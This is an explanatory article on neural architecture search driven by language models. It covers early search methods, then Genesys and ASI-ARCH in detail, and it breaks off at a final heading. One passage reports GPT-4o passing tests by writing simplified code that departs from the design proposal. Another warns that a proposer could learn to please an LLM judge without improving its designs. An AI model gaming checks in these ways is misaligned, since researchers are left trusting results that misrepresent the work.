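# Automated neural architecture design with language models: evolutionary search, automatic checking and oversight

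## What is neural architecture search, and what changed when language models began to write the candidates?

Neural architecture search is the automated design of neural networks. A program proposes a structure, trains a network with it, measures how well the network performs, and uses the result to decide what to propose next. The first work of this kind dates from the late 1980s, and the field grew quickly after 2016. For most of that time, a person had to specify in advance every part that the search could use. Since about 2022, language models have increasingly been used to propose the designs. They write each one as ordinary program code, so people no longer have to list the permitted parts. Two systems from 2025, Genesys from the Allen Institute for AI and ASI-ARCH from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and partners, use such a loop to redesign language models.

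### Networks, blocks and scores

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and its architecture is which operations it applies and how they connect. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes standard machine learning as optimising parameters within a fixed architecture. Architecture search varies the architecture itself.

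A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. In pre-training, the first long stage of training, the model works through a large body of text in batches. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. This reduces the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true next token, averaged over the text. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 20 is about as uncertain as someone choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Benchmark accuracy, the share of right answers on a fixed set of test questions, is closer to what people want from a model. But very small models often score near the level of guessing, so accuracy alone can be a poor way to tell small candidates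 apart.

Most language models turn each token into a list of numbers, pass the lists through a stack of repeated blocks, and compute the prediction from the last block's output. *Language Modeling by Language Models* (Cheng, Clark and Richardson, 2025), the paper behind Genesys, defines a block as a piece of code that takes in an array of numbers and returns an array of the same shape. Because the shapes match, an engineer can replace one block with another without changing the rest of the model, which makes blocks convenient to search over.

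### Attention and its cheaper rivals

The standard block is the transformer block, which dates from 2017, and its central operation is attention. For each token, the model computes a query, a key and a value, each of which is a list of numbers. It then compares the token's query with the key of every token so far, converts the results into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. The calculation excludes later tokens, a rule called causality, because a model that is learning to predict the next token must not see it.

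A text of *n* tokens therefore needs *n*(*n* + 1)/2 comparisons, or about half a million for 1,000 tokens and about 50 million for 10,000. A text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons, and most alternative architectures try to avoid this growth.

Linear attention drops the step that makes the attention weights sum to one, so the model can store a single matrix *S* of fixed size instead of every earlier token. For each token with key *k* and value *v*, the model adds *vk*ᵀ to *S*, and a query *q* retrieves *Sq*. The work per token is constant, so the total grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Ren and colleagues trace the idea to a 1991 network by Jürgen Schmidhuber, who co-wrote their survey.

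A matrix of fixed size cannot hold a long text exactly, and new entries blur old ones. DeltaNet reduces the blurring by first looking up what *S* already returns for the key and then writing only the correction, so *S* becomes *S* + *β*(*v* − *Sk*)*k*ᵀ, where *β* sets the strength of the write. Mamba2, which Tri Dao and Albert Gu published in 2024, lets old entries fade. Its matrix becomes *aS* + *vk*ᵀ, where *a* is a factor between 0 and 1 that the model computes for each token. People have tried only a few of the endless possible update rules, which is why automating the search is appealing.

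### Search before language models

The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018) divides every method into three parts. The search space is the set of architectures the method can express. The search strategy is the rule for choosing which of them to try next. Performance estimation is how a candidate gets its score. The most direct way is to train the candidate and test it on data it has not seen. Full training takes a lot of compute, so most researchers use a shorter run, a smaller network or less data, and hope that the candidates rank in the same order as they would after full training.

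Zoph and Le (2016), two researchers at Google Brain, made the field popular with *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*. Their proposer was a small neural network that built image classifiers layer by layer. Each layer was a convolution, which slides small filters across an image, and for each one the proposer chose the filters' height (1, 3, 5 or 7), width (from the same four numbers) and number (24, 36, 48 or 64). Zoph and Le trained every classifier and used its accuracy as a reward, which made the proposer more likely to repeat choices that had led to accurate classifiers. The best of 12,800 candidates had an error rate of 3.65% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, which was close to the best human designs of the day. A second search, for language modeling, found a design with a perplexity of 62.4 on a small standard corpus, 3.6 points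 better than the previous record.

Zoph and Le's search took a huge amount of computation, training 800 networks at a time on 800 graphics processors (GPUs). Elsken and colleagues report that it lasted three to four weeks. Another survey, *AutoML* (2019), gives 28 days, which works out at 22,400 GPU-days for one search.

Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, got similar quality from a much simpler strategy, whose skeleton is still visible in many of the systems that use language models. Their search starts with 100 trained networks of random design and then repeats a short cycle:

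1. Draw 25 networks at random from the population.
2. Take the most accurate of the 25 as the parent.
3. Copy the parent's architecture and make one random change, either rewiring a connection or swapping one operation for another. (About one time in twenty the copy stays as it is.)
4. Train the child from scratch for 25 passes over the data and measure its accuracy on images kept aside for the purpose.
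5. Add the child to the population and remove the oldest network, however good it is.

Step 5 removes the oldest network, whereas the usual practice was to remove the worst one in the sample. Training is noisy, so a mediocre architecture sometimes scores well by luck. If only weak networks are removed, a lucky one can stay for the whole experiment and fill the population with its children. When every network is removed at a certain age, an architecture can last only if it is passed on to new networks, and each of these has to train well from scratch. Real and colleagues offered this explanation as a conjecture. They then built a toy problem in which noise was the only difficulty, and removing the oldest network did better there too.

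One run evaluated 20,000 networks in about seven days on 450 GPUs, or roughly 3,150 GPU-days in total and a little under four GPU-hours per network. The team then enlarged the best network and trained it on ImageNet, a dataset of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The enlarged network reached 83.9% accuracy and was the first evolved image classifier to surpass those designed by hand.

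The same team also ran a search that picked architectures at random from the same space. Elsken and colleagues report that random search reached an error of about 4% on CIFAR-10, compared with about 3.5% for both evolution and reinforcement learning. Much of the quality seems to have come from the search space, which people had built.

That space allowed eight operations, all familiar from image classifiers, and five pairs of them per block. People also decided how to stack the blocks and how many to use. A space like this can contain a huge number of networks that are all of the same kind. Zoph and Le's space offers 64 settings per layer, which gives more than 10²⁷ different networks of 15 layers, but every one is a stack of convolutions, so a search over them would never find attention. Elsken and colleagues also concluded in 2018 that architectures from such a space "cannot differ fundamentally"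 from known ones and so are unlikely to beat them by much.

Researchers had good reason to accept the limit, since a smaller space takes less computation to search. Searching for one repeatable block instead of a whole network had already made the process about seven times faster. Later methods reduced the search to a few GPU-days by training one large network that contained all the candidates, which tied the search even more tightly to what its builders had included. Each new kind of task also needed a new search space. Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, mention one attempt to avoid the limit by assembling models from basic mathematical operations, but say it required a prohibitive amount of computation.

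### Language models as the source of mutations

Program code can express any architecture, so it is the natural place to look in a search that isn't limited to a predefined set of options. Genetic programming, which evolves computer programs through mutation and selection, had tried this for decades, but a random edit to a program usually breaks it.

*Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) replaced random edits with edits written by a language model. The model was trained on changes that programmers had made to real software, each paired with the programmer's short note on its purpose. Given a program and a note such as "Small change to make_walker function", it produced a plausible edit. In one test, the team planted up to five bugs in a short function and asked for a repair in a single mutation. Conventional random mutation never fixed all five in 100,000 attempts,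 while the language model could. General-purpose models with a suitable prompt did better still, so nobody needed to train a special model for the job. The main experiment evolved simulated walking robots and produced hundreds of thousands of working programs from one mediocre starting design.

*EvoPrompting* (Chen, Dohan and So, 2023) applied the method to neural architectures. Its prompt contained the code of two earlier networks, each under a header giving its size and accuracy. A third header specified a network 10% smaller than the smaller parent and 2% more accurate than the better one, and the language model wrote the code for it. A full search produced 1,600 candidates over ten rounds, and between rounds the team tuned the language model on the results so far. Fitness combined low error with small size, with a ceiling on error so that networks too small to be useful would not score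 well.

On a benchmark that tests how well networks imitate 30 textbook algorithms, the designs beat the best existing model on 21. Prompting the same language model with a few examples, without the evolutionary loop, did not work. Chen and colleagues write that the language model's vocabulary "replaces the search space". This describes the change fairly, though a model's training data presumably steers it towards already published designs.

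The next two systems applied the same approach to problems outside neural networks. FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) describe in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, paired an unmodified language model with an automatic evaluator and a database of the programs that had passed. After about a million samples, it found a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, larger than any that mathematicians had known. Such a set is easy to check, because three points are either in a line or not. Architecture search has no such exact test. Its scores come from short, noisy training runs, the same problem that led Real and colleagues to remove their oldest networks.

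FunSearch evolved single functions, but its successor can rewrite entire codebases, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025). The paper also reports that the system found a faster way to carry out a matrix multiplication, which cut the training time of the company's Gemini models by 1% without changing their architecture. *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the system as a regular tool for designing the company's AI chips. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists several similar open-source programs from outside Google, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve.

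Small searches now take little compute. *Resource-Efficient Iterative LLM-Based NAS with Feedback Memory* (Gu, Ignatov and Timofte, 2026) reports running 2,000 rounds in about 18 GPU-hours on one consumer graphics card. This figure is not directly comparable with the 22,400 GPU-days of Zoph and Le's early search, because Gu and colleagues trained each candidate for one pass over the data, while Zoph and Le used 50. Gu and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 scores were around 70%, whereas Zoph and Le's best network, after further tuning, classified more than 96% of the test images correctly.

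Genesys is an example of the current loop. The proposer, a group of language models, takes one or two parents from an archive of earlier designs, reads related research papers, and writes a new block as code. A checker then tests, among other things, that the code runs, that training can adjust all its parameters, and that it preserves causality. Genesys then trains the candidates that pass, from scratch, at sizes from 14 million to 350 million parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards. A candidate's fitness is its average performance on a set of benchmarks. Its code and scores go into the archive, where it can become a parent. In the experiments Cheng and colleagues report, Genesys produced 1,162 new designs and trained 1,062 of them. Most such systems start with human-made designs in the archive, but *EvoTreeNAD* (Yu, Jiu and colleagues, 2026) starts with an empty archive and has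 the language model write the first architecture too.

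## How does a language model turn an idea into a working new architecture?

Genesys designs a candidate in two stages. First, one language model writes a research proposal and another reviews it. Then three more models turn the accepted proposal into code, one piece at a time. Cheng and colleagues publish the record of one candidate, VQH, from its proposal and review to the finished program. They ranked VQH among the five best designs of their full run, so it is an example of the process going well.

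The five models act as proposal writer (the paper's term is "proposer"), reviewer, planner, coder and observer. Before each design, Genesys randomly picks a model for each role from OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1-preview and o1-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with different odds for each role. All four date from 2024, so the success rates below reflect how well language models wrote code then.

### A block as a tree of units

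The blocks that Genesys writes average about 180 lines of code, not counting comments and tests. Rewriting a whole block for every new idea would risk mistakes by the language model, so Genesys divides each block into units. Like a whole block, a unit takes in an array *X* and returns one of the same shape. It also receives and updates *Z*, a collection of named values that can hold anything else units need to share, such as a stored memory. In the paper's notation, every unit has the type (*X*, *Z*) → (*X*, *Z*).

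Any unit can therefore feed any other, and a chain of units is itself a unit. This turns a block into a tree in which each unit calls the units below it. In a transformer, the units below the root include multi-head attention (several attention calculations run in parallel), a small network that processes each token separately, a step that keeps the numbers in a steady range, and a step that encodes the order of the tokens. The median Genesys design has five units.

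Cheng and colleagues prove that any program of this type has such a tree. If a program is a composition of smaller programs of the same type, they split it and repeat the process on each part. Otherwise, the program becomes a tree with a single node. Where a function's input and output differ in type, they wrap it in code that converts to the shared type and back. The tree format can therefore represent any architecture. But because a single node counts as a tree, the theorem does not guarantee that the pieces will be small or meaningful. That depends on how the language model divides the code.

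Genesys makes new designs from these trees in three ways, and chooses among them at random:

- **Mutation** (probability 0.75) takes one parent and replaces a single unit, along with everything below it. In one of the paper's examples, the parent is RWKV6, a modern recurrent network and one of the five starting designs. Genesys removes its feedforward unit and puts a new unit called SpectralAdaptiveRWKV6Attention in its place.
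- **Crossover** (0.2) takes two parents and builds a new block from their units. The paper's example combines units from Mamba2 and the transformer. The instructions discourage the proposal writer from inventing new units here.
- **Design from scratch** (0.05) starts with an empty tree.

Crossover becomes available only after 20 rounds and design from scratch after 30, so the search begins with small changes to known architectures. For mutation, the model also has instructions to make a local edit that affects as few units as possible. If a child differs from its parent in one unit, a difference in their scores probably comes from that unit if it is larger than the noise in training.

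### From the literature to a proposal

Cheng and colleagues manually assembled a library of 297 papers on language model architectures. They took papers mainly from the previous three years of leading machine learning conferences, and added preprints that had attracted citations or discussion on social media. They left out work on unusual training methods, hardware-specific optimisation and specialised applications. Public code was available for 185 papers. Five of these supplied the starting designs. For the other 180, the team extracted the code of the block or of the paper's main method, so that a model could read the implementation as well as the description.

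The model that writes the proposal receives the parent's code, original proposal and test results. It also receives a few papers and earlier designs as inspiration, and up to two existing proposals based on the same parent, which it must not repeat. It can then search the library, academic databases and the web over several rounds. The search results disappear after each round, so the model has to write down anything it will need later. The finished proposal contains a motivation, a summary of related work, a mathematical argument for the change and a sketch of the code.

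VQH's proposal combines three existing ideas. The first is a gate that decides how much of an old state to keep at each token:

*h*ₜ = *s*ₜ*h*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − *s*ₜ)*c*ₜ

Here *h*ₜ is the state at token *t*, *c*ₜ is new information from that token, and the gate *s*ₜ lies between 0 and 1. All multiplications are element by element. The second idea, vector quantization, replaces each state with the nearest entry in a learned table to save memory. The third is a set of memories. At each token, the first adds the current result to what it held one token earlier, the second to what it held two tokens earlier, and so on.

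### Review by another model

The reviewer acts as a strict peer reviewer. It runs its own literature search, compares the proposal with the most similar earlier ones, and rates it from 0 to 5. A proposal needs at least 4.0 to pass. If it fails, the proposal writer revises it using the reviewer's comments. Genesys drops a proposal after five failures.

VQH passed review with a score of 4.5. The reviewer called the combination apparently novel and the mathematics solid, but listed the lack of experimental results as a concern, despite instructions not to expect any at this stage. The proposal's reference list still had placeholders in place of two papers' identifying numbers.

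Cheng and colleagues set the threshold at 4 because language models tend to be encouraging even when told to be harsh. The average rating was 3.91 and the median 4.2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never rated a proposal at 3.0 or below, and GPT-4o used only five different ratings in the whole experiment. The two o1 models spread their ratings more widely.

Among the designs that Genesys trained, the language-model reviewer's ratings had almost no correlation with fitness (an absolute coefficient of about 0.04). The reviewer may still be good at rejecting bad ideas, because proposals rated below 4 were never trained and so are missing from this comparison. But the paper reports no experiment without the reviewer, so its value as a filter is unknown.

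### From a proposal to code

The planner, coder and observer then build the new part of the tree from the top down:

1. The planner picks a unit that still needs code and tells the coder what to watch for, without giving implementation details.
2. The coder writes the unit, with a description and at least one test of its own. If the unit is complicated, the coder can declare smaller units below it and leave them for later.
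3. Genesys fills every unwritten unit with a placeholder that passes *X* and *Z* through unchanged, so that the whole block can already run.
4. The checker tests the format of the code and then the behaviour of the unit and the entire block.
5. The observer, another language model, compares the code with the proposal and with similar existing units, and rates it out of 5. The threshold is 3.
6. If both the checker and the observer pass the unit, Genesys freezes it and moves on to the next. Otherwise it restores the tree to its previous state, and the coder tries again with the error reports and the observer's comments.

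During a mutation, the coder can change only units within the part of the tree selected in the proposal. After five failures on one unit, Genesys abandons the attempt and returns to the proposal later, up to five times.

The shared type affects the finished code. VQH's proposal concatenates its memories, so with three memories the output is three times as wide as the input and the block would not fit into the stack. The finished code therefore has an extra layer that brings the output back to the input's width.

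Even with this much structure, the coder most often needed five steps to finish a round of coding, including debugging. It wrote about 93 lines at a time. The average design cost $28.63 in model fees, $6.09 for the proposal and $22.54 for the code, or roughly $33,000 for 1,162 designs. More expensive designs were hardly any better, with a correlation of 0.04 between cost and fitness.

### The arithmetic of writing one unit at a time

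Suppose a block has eight units and the coder has a 0.7 chance of getting each one right. If the coder writes the whole block at once, the chance that all eight are right is 0.7⁸, or about 6%. The coder then needs about 17 attempts on average, which comes to about 139 unit drafts at eight per attempt. If Genesys freezes each unit as soon as it works, each unit takes 1/0.7 drafts on average, so the block takes 8/0.7, or about 11.

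For *N* units with success probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_N, writing everything at once takes an average of 1/(*p*₁ × … × *p*_N) full attempts, while writing one unit at a time takes an average of 1/*p*₁ + … + 1/*p*_N unit drafts. The number of full attempts grows exponentially with *N*, but the number of unit drafts grows only linearly.

The size of the advantage depends heavily on the success rate, the number of units and what is counted. Cheng and colleagues count calls to the model, and a call that writes a whole block counts the same as a call that writes one unit. In the example, this makes the comparison 17 against 11 instead of 139 against 11. At the same success rate, a block of five units, the median in Genesys, would need about 6 calls if written all at once and about 7 if written unit by unit. With a success rate of 0.3, those five units would take about 412 attempts at the full block,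 or about 17 drafts of single units. At 0.95, eight units would take about 12 unit drafts if written all at once and between 8 and 9 if written unit by unit, so the method matters less as models get better at writing code.

The calculation also rests on the assumption that every attempt is independent, with a fixed chance of success. There are several reasons to doubt this:

- The coder sees the error messages from its last attempt, so a second try should have a better chance than the first. On the other hand, a model that has misunderstood the proposal may make the same mistake five times.
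- Units succeed or fail together to some extent. A coder that understands the design well is likely to get most of the units right, so the chance of writing a whole block correctly is higher than the product of the separate chances.
- Freezing has a cost. Once Genesys accepts a parent unit, the coder can't change it while writing the units below. If the parent fails to pass down a value that they need, every later attempt starts with a handicap, and no number of retries will fix it.
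- The formula allows unlimited retries, whereas Genesys stops after five. With a success rate of 0.7, about 2% of eight-unit blocks would hit that limit. In the actual run, 6.3% of design sessions failed before test training.

### How much each part of the system helps

Cheng and colleagues tested the coding stage on 100 proposals from their full run. They removed one part of the system at a time and counted how often the finished code passed every check. They also tried direct prompting, in which a model writes the whole block with no planner, observer, checker or division into units.

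| Version | Valid code | Average attempts | Average token cost | Average lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 92% | 2.6 | 15.0 | 181 |
| Without planner | 91% | 2.6 | 16.0 | 218 |
| Without observer | 89% | 2.6 | 12.1 | 211 |
| Without unit-by-unit writing | 73% | 3.0 | 7.9 | 75 |
| Without checker | 30% | 2.4 | 2.9 | 167 |
| Direct prompting | 6% | 1.1 | 0.3 | 49 |

The costs are apparently in dollars, which the paper uses for design costs elsewhere. The difference between 92% and 6% is the improvement of about 86 percentage points that Cheng and colleagues highlight in their abstract.

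The checker makes by far the largest difference, partly because it also defines success. In the full system, the coder can revise its code until the tests pass, but without the checker it never sees the results of the tests it has to pass. The comparison is good evidence that error reports help a model write code that runs, but it provides little evidence about whether the code is faithful to the proposal.

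Unit-by-unit writing raises the success rate from 73% to 92%, a much smaller gain than one might expect from the exponential formula. The formula applies to two ways of writing the same block, but the blocks in this experiment differed. Code written without the division into units was less than half as long, and Cheng and colleagues say that these simpler versions often produced trivial networks. Dividing the work seems to have let the models attempt more complicated designs and complete more of them.

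Removing the planner or the observer changed the result by one to three proposals out of 100, which could easily be chance. Cheng and colleagues argue that both matter for the order of the work and the quality of the designs. They may be right, especially about the observer, because its main job is to judge faithfulness and novelty, and the experiment measured neither.

The simpler methods cost less per valid design in this experiment. Dividing the average cost by the success rate gives about $16 for the full system, $11 without unit-by-unit writing and $5 for direct prompting. One reason the full system costs more is that the coder rereads the proposal and the existing code for every unit, which adds token charges each time. Direct prompting averaged only 1.1 attempts, so more retries might have raised its success rate.

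Cheng and colleagues defend the more expensive approach with a second formula. The expected number of improvements is *QEB*/*c*, where *B* is the budget, *c* the cost of a design, *E* the chance that it is valid and *Q* the chance that it improves on what the search already has. A more expensive method therefore yields more improvements for the same budget if it raises *QE* by a larger factor than it raises *c*. With the figures in the table, the full system does better than direct prompting only if its *Q* is more than about 3.3 times as high. Counting the cost of test training, which every valid design incurs, would lower that threshold. The full system may well exceed it, since many of the directly prompted designs were trivial, but Cheng and colleagues did not measure *Q* for the two methods.

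### When the code drifts from the idea

A model that must both follow a proposal and pass a set of tests can pass the tests by departing from the proposal. Cheng and colleagues saw GPT-4o sometimes do this by writing a simplified version, so they never used it as the coder.

VQH's code also departs from its proposal, although it passed both the checker and the observer. In the proposal, the gate combines each token's information with the state at the previous token, which is how information would travel along the text. In the code Cheng and colleagues print, the gating unit looks for the previous state in *Z*, but *Z* carries values between blocks, not between tokens. If the unit finds no state there, it uses zeros. The gate therefore never moves information between tokens.

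The memory unit has a similar fault. The proposal describes memories that build up over the whole text, but the printed code lets each block look back at most three tokens further than the block before it. None of this causes an error. The coder's instructions require every unit to handle missing inputs so that the checks don't fail, which means a broken connection between units can go unnoticed. The paper's summary of VQH still describes the memory as proposed, but VQH's score is evidence about the code, not about the proposed idea.

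Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* that a coder who works from a high-level description tends to produce something other than the intended design, a problem they call "implementation drift". To avoid this, their system, ASI-ARCH, has a single agent, the Researcher, explain the reasoning behind a new architecture and write its code in the same pass. The Researcher draws on summaries of past experiments and on about 150 short entries distilled from around 100 papers on linear attention. Each entry records a method, the situation it suits and its historical context.

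Each new design is then checked for novelty. Software finds the five earlier designs with the most similar stated motivations, and a language model judges whether the new one is more than a superficial variant. Automated analysis and another language model then review the code. If the design fails either check, the Researcher gets specific feedback and revises it. If the code crashes once training starts, a debugging agent gets the full error log and fixes the details without changing the design's structure.

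Writing the idea and the code together removes one handover where meaning can get lost. The two can still disagree, because a model's description of code it has just written can be wrong. Genesys at least has a separate observer to compare them, although it missed the faults in VQH. Xu and colleagues do not compare the single pass with a two-stage version in their main experiments, so the case for the single pass rests on their reasoning.

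Xu and colleagues compared ASI-ARCH as a whole with OpenEvolve, a general-purpose program for evolving code. Both systems used DeepSeek-V4-Flash and had 120 attempts each. ASI-ARCH produced a usable design in 37.4% of attempts and OpenEvolve in 8.3%. Cheng and colleagues report 92% for Genesys, the other system built for architecture design, but they count proposals that had already passed review and allow several tries at each. Xu and colleagues count every raw attempt, so the lower figure does not mean that ASI-ARCH writes worse code.

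## How does the search decide which candidates to keep and which to train at larger scale?

Once a candidate's code runs, the search decides whether to use it as a parent for new designs and whether to spend more computing time on it. Both decisions rest mostly on scores from small, short training runs. The systems differ in how much weight they give those scores and in how easily they can return to a design they passed over.

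### Fitness and confidence in Genesys

Genesys makes the two decisions in separate processes that run in parallel and share one archive. Designer processes pick parents and write new code, while training processes pick designs from the archive, choose a model size and run the test training. The archive starts with five human-made designs: a GPT-style transformer, Mamba2, RWKV6, RetNet and TTT.

Besides its fitness, every design in the archive has a confidence, which is the number of model sizes at which Genesys has trained it. Cheng and colleagues divide the designs at the top quarter of each measure, which gives four groups:

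| | Trained at more sizes | Trained at fewer sizes |
|---|---|---|
| **Higher fitness** | Main source of parents | First in line for training at another size |
| **Lower fitness** | Occasional parents, for variety | Occasional further training |

Within a group, Genesys favours designs with a higher rank but sometimes picks one at random.

Genesys tracks confidence because a high score from one small run may be luck. Real and colleagues dealt with this problem by removing the oldest networks. Genesys instead keeps every design and tests the promising ones again at another size, which also shows whether they still do well as they grow.

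### The ladder of scales

Genesys trains fewer models as their size increases, an approach Cheng and colleagues call the "Ladder of Scales". At the smallest scale, it trains about 1,000 models of 14 million parameters on 0.7 billion tokens each. At the largest, it trains five models of 350 million parameters on 50 billion tokens each.

The compute for a training run is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. By that measure, one run at the largest scale uses about 1,800 times as much compute as one at the smallest, and the five largest runs together use about nine times as much as all 1,000 small ones. Training all 1,000 designs at the largest scale would have used 200 times as much compute as training five.

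Genesys also controls when larger training runs become available. At the start, it can train only at the smallest model size. For each larger size, it releases one run after a set number of runs at the size below. For example, if that number were four, every four runs at the smallest size would release one run at the next size. Without this rule, early designs could use up the whole budget for large models before the search had found anything better.

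The ladder depends on the ranking of designs in small models predicting their ranking in large ones. Cheng and colleagues base this assumption on research into scaling laws, which suggests that performance at different sizes is correlated. A correlation is enough to make the ladder better than choosing at random, but it will still discard any design whose advantage appears only in larger models.

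### Removing one source of information at a time

To find out what drives the improvement, Cheng and colleagues ran Genesys for 300 designs with different parts removed. One version had no access to research papers. Another chose designs at random, without using the results of test training. A third could use only the five starting designs as parents, so no new design could build on another. The last had the same restriction, but its language models could read the new designs as background material.

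Fitness was averaged over a window of 50 designs that moved forward 25 designs at a time. The gains below appear to be relative to the fitness at the start. Steadiness is the average change from one window to the next divided by the standard deviation of those changes, which investors call the Sharpe ratio.

| Version | Gain after 300 designs | Peak gain | Steadiness | Errors in test training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
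| Full system | 4.10% | 4.16% | 0.69 | 8.6% |
| No research papers | 3.37% | 3.67% | 0.57 | 7.7% |
| No test-training results | 2.20% | 2.33% | 0.26 | 27.3% |
| Only starting designs as parents | 0.01% | 0.69% | 0.00 | 21.1% |
| Same, with new designs as background | 2.81% | 4.61% | 0.20 | 23.7% |

The archive matters most, since there was almost no progress when every design had to start from one of the five human-made ones. Letting the models read about the new designs recovered much of the gain and produced a higher peak than the full system's, although Cheng and colleagues describe the full system's peak as the highest. But that version was much less steady. Its average fitness fell by 2.46% at one point, while the full system's largest fall was 0.38%.

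After 300 designs, the version without test results had still gained 2.20%, so about half of the full system's improvement by then seems to have come from building on earlier designs, even randomly chosen ones. Selection mattered more as the search went on. After 500 designs, the full system had gained 5.87%, while the gain without test results had fallen to 1.69%.

When the search used test results, there were also far fewer failures in later test training, plausibly because a design that has trained successfully is a safer parent. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because the error rate was also above 20% when all the parents were established human designs.

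The full run of 1,000 designs raised average fitness by at most 8.13%, from about 58.5 to 63.3 on a scale of 100. By then progress was less steady (0.27) and showed signs of levelling off. Cheng and colleagues give one figure for each version and don't report how much results varied over repeated runs. The large differences are probably real, but the 0.7-point gap between the versions with and without research papers could be chance.

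### How ASI-ARCH runs its search

ASI-ARCH, the system that Xu and colleagues built to improve on DeltaNet, keeps a ranked pool of its 50 best designs. Each round has three steps:

1. The Researcher receives one parent, drawn from the top ten, and four designs from places 11 to 50 as further examples. It writes a new design and its code.
2. The Engineer trains the design and calculates its fitness. An automatic monitor stops any run that is more than twice as slow as the baseline, takes too long to compile or has a suspiciously low loss.
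3. The Analyzer compares the result with those of the parent and of other designs from the same parent, and writes an explanation of what seems to have helped or hurt. Its description of the design's weaknesses then serves as a search query for the system's roughly 150 knowledge entries, and the three closest matches go to the Researcher.

Comparing a design with its close relatives is a low-compute substitute for a controlled experiment. If two designs differ in only a few parts, those parts may explain the difference in their scores, but with only one training run of each, the difference could also be noise.

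Several such rounds run at the same time. The pool does not change for the first 200 experiments, which keeps the search from settling too early on a few designs. After that, the pool updates after every 50 new results.

Xu and colleagues used three model sizes. They trained all 1,773 candidates at 20 million parameters on 1 billion tokens, which took about 10,000 GPU-hours, or between five and six per candidate. Of these, 1,350 beat DeltaNet and passed the other filters, so the requirement to beat the baseline ruled out at most a quarter of the candidates. The team selected about 150 for training at 340 million parameters, again on 1 billion tokens, and then trained five at 1.3 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens.

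The results for the 105 best designs at 340 million parameters show that a design's rank can change a lot with model size. HyenaMAFR had the highest benchmark average at 20 million parameters, 40.69%, but its 43.38% at 340 million was slightly below the middle of the group. The best design at 340 million was OutputAwareMultiScaleRouter, with 44.58%. At 20 million it scored only 37.03%, less than half a point above Gated DeltaNet, a refined human-made version of DeltaNet.

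This is partly due to noise. The small models answered only 500 questions per benchmark, so an average over seven benchmarks has a sampling error of about 0.8 points. The comparison also leaves out the designs that had already failed, and a small test may be much better at detecting bad designs than at ranking good ones. In image classification, Yu and colleagues found a positive correlation between scores from short runs and accuracy after full training. Still, if ASI-ARCH had taken only the few best small models to the next size, it would probably have left out the eventual leader.

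### A score that includes an opinion

ASI-ARCH's fitness combines two measurements with the opinion of a language model:

Fitness = ⅓ [σ(Δ_loss) + σ(Δ_benchmark) + *J*]

Δ_loss and Δ_benchmark are the candidate's improvements over DeltaNet in training loss and benchmark accuracy. The sigmoid function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ) maps each to a value between 0 and 1. The value is 0.5 when there is no improvement, rises fastest near that point, and levels off toward 1 as the improvement grows. The system rejects any candidate whose loss is more than 10% below the baseline, because such a result is more likely to come from an information leak than from a good design.

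*J* is the judge's score. A language model rates the design from 1 to 10 for qualities such as novelty, efficiency, complexity and elegance of implementation, and the system converts the rating *s* to (*s* − 1)/9. The reference points are DeltaNet, rated 5, and Gated DeltaNet, rated 10.

In an invented example, candidate A is always two percentage points ahead of candidate B on both measurements, but the judge gives A a 5 and B a 7. The result depends on how steep the sigmoid is. Here, an improvement of Δ percent counts as σ(Δ/2).

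| Stage of the search | Candidate | Improvement in loss and in benchmarks | Judge's rating | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | A | 2% each | 5 | (0.731 + 0.731 + 0.444)/3 = 0.64 |
| Early | B | 0% each | 7 | (0.500 + 0.500 + 0.667)/3 = 0.56 |
| Late | A | 8% each | 5 | (0.982 + 0.982 + 0.444)/3 = 0.80 |
| Late | B | 6% each | 7 | (0.953 + 0.953 + 0.667)/3 = 0.86 |

Early in the search, A wins because of its better measurements. Later, the same lead counts for much less and B wins. By then A's two measured terms can rise by only 0.036 combined, while one point from the judge adds 0.111, so no improvement in loss or benchmarks could make up for a one-point difference in the judge's score. The steeper the slope, the earlier this happens.

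In Xu and colleagues' main run, the average fitness of the pool rose quickly over the first 400 or so candidates and began to flatten at around 900, while the underlying loss and benchmark scores kept improving. They intended this, to stop any one measurement from dominating and to push the later search towards more principled and varied designs. There is a good case for limiting the measured terms, because the benchmarks are noisy at this size and a search that rewards every small gain will select some candidates that scored well by chance.

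The risk is that the search starts to select for whatever the judge scores highly, rather than for better designs. Xu and colleagues cite the steady rise in the judge's scores as evidence that the formula worked as planned, but selecting on a score tends to raise it whether or not it measures anything useful. A language model may give higher scores to a familiar style of code or a persuasive account of why a design is new, and a proposer that sees which designs scored well can learn to supply both without improving the design. Genesys gives another reason for concern, since its reviewer's ratings had almost no correlation with the fitness of the designs it approved. However, that reviewer saw only proposals, while ASI-ARCH's judge assesses finished designs.

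The measurements limit the effect of any errors the judge makes, because a candidate must beat DeltaNet on them before it can move to a larger size, and the larger models get their own tests. But the judge's assessment also counts toward the final ranking. Running the search again without the judge and comparing the best designs at 340 million parameters would test the judge's influence directly, but Xu and colleagues report no such run in their main experiments.

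Xu and colleagues report that, of the 105 leading designs, about 78% of those found after the first 900 candidates had a parent among the first 900. They take this as a sign that the search is broad and makes good use of strong earlier results. It may also mean that newer designs rarely reached the top ten, from which the search picks parents, because their better measurements barely raised their fitness.

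### Judging a design by its descendants

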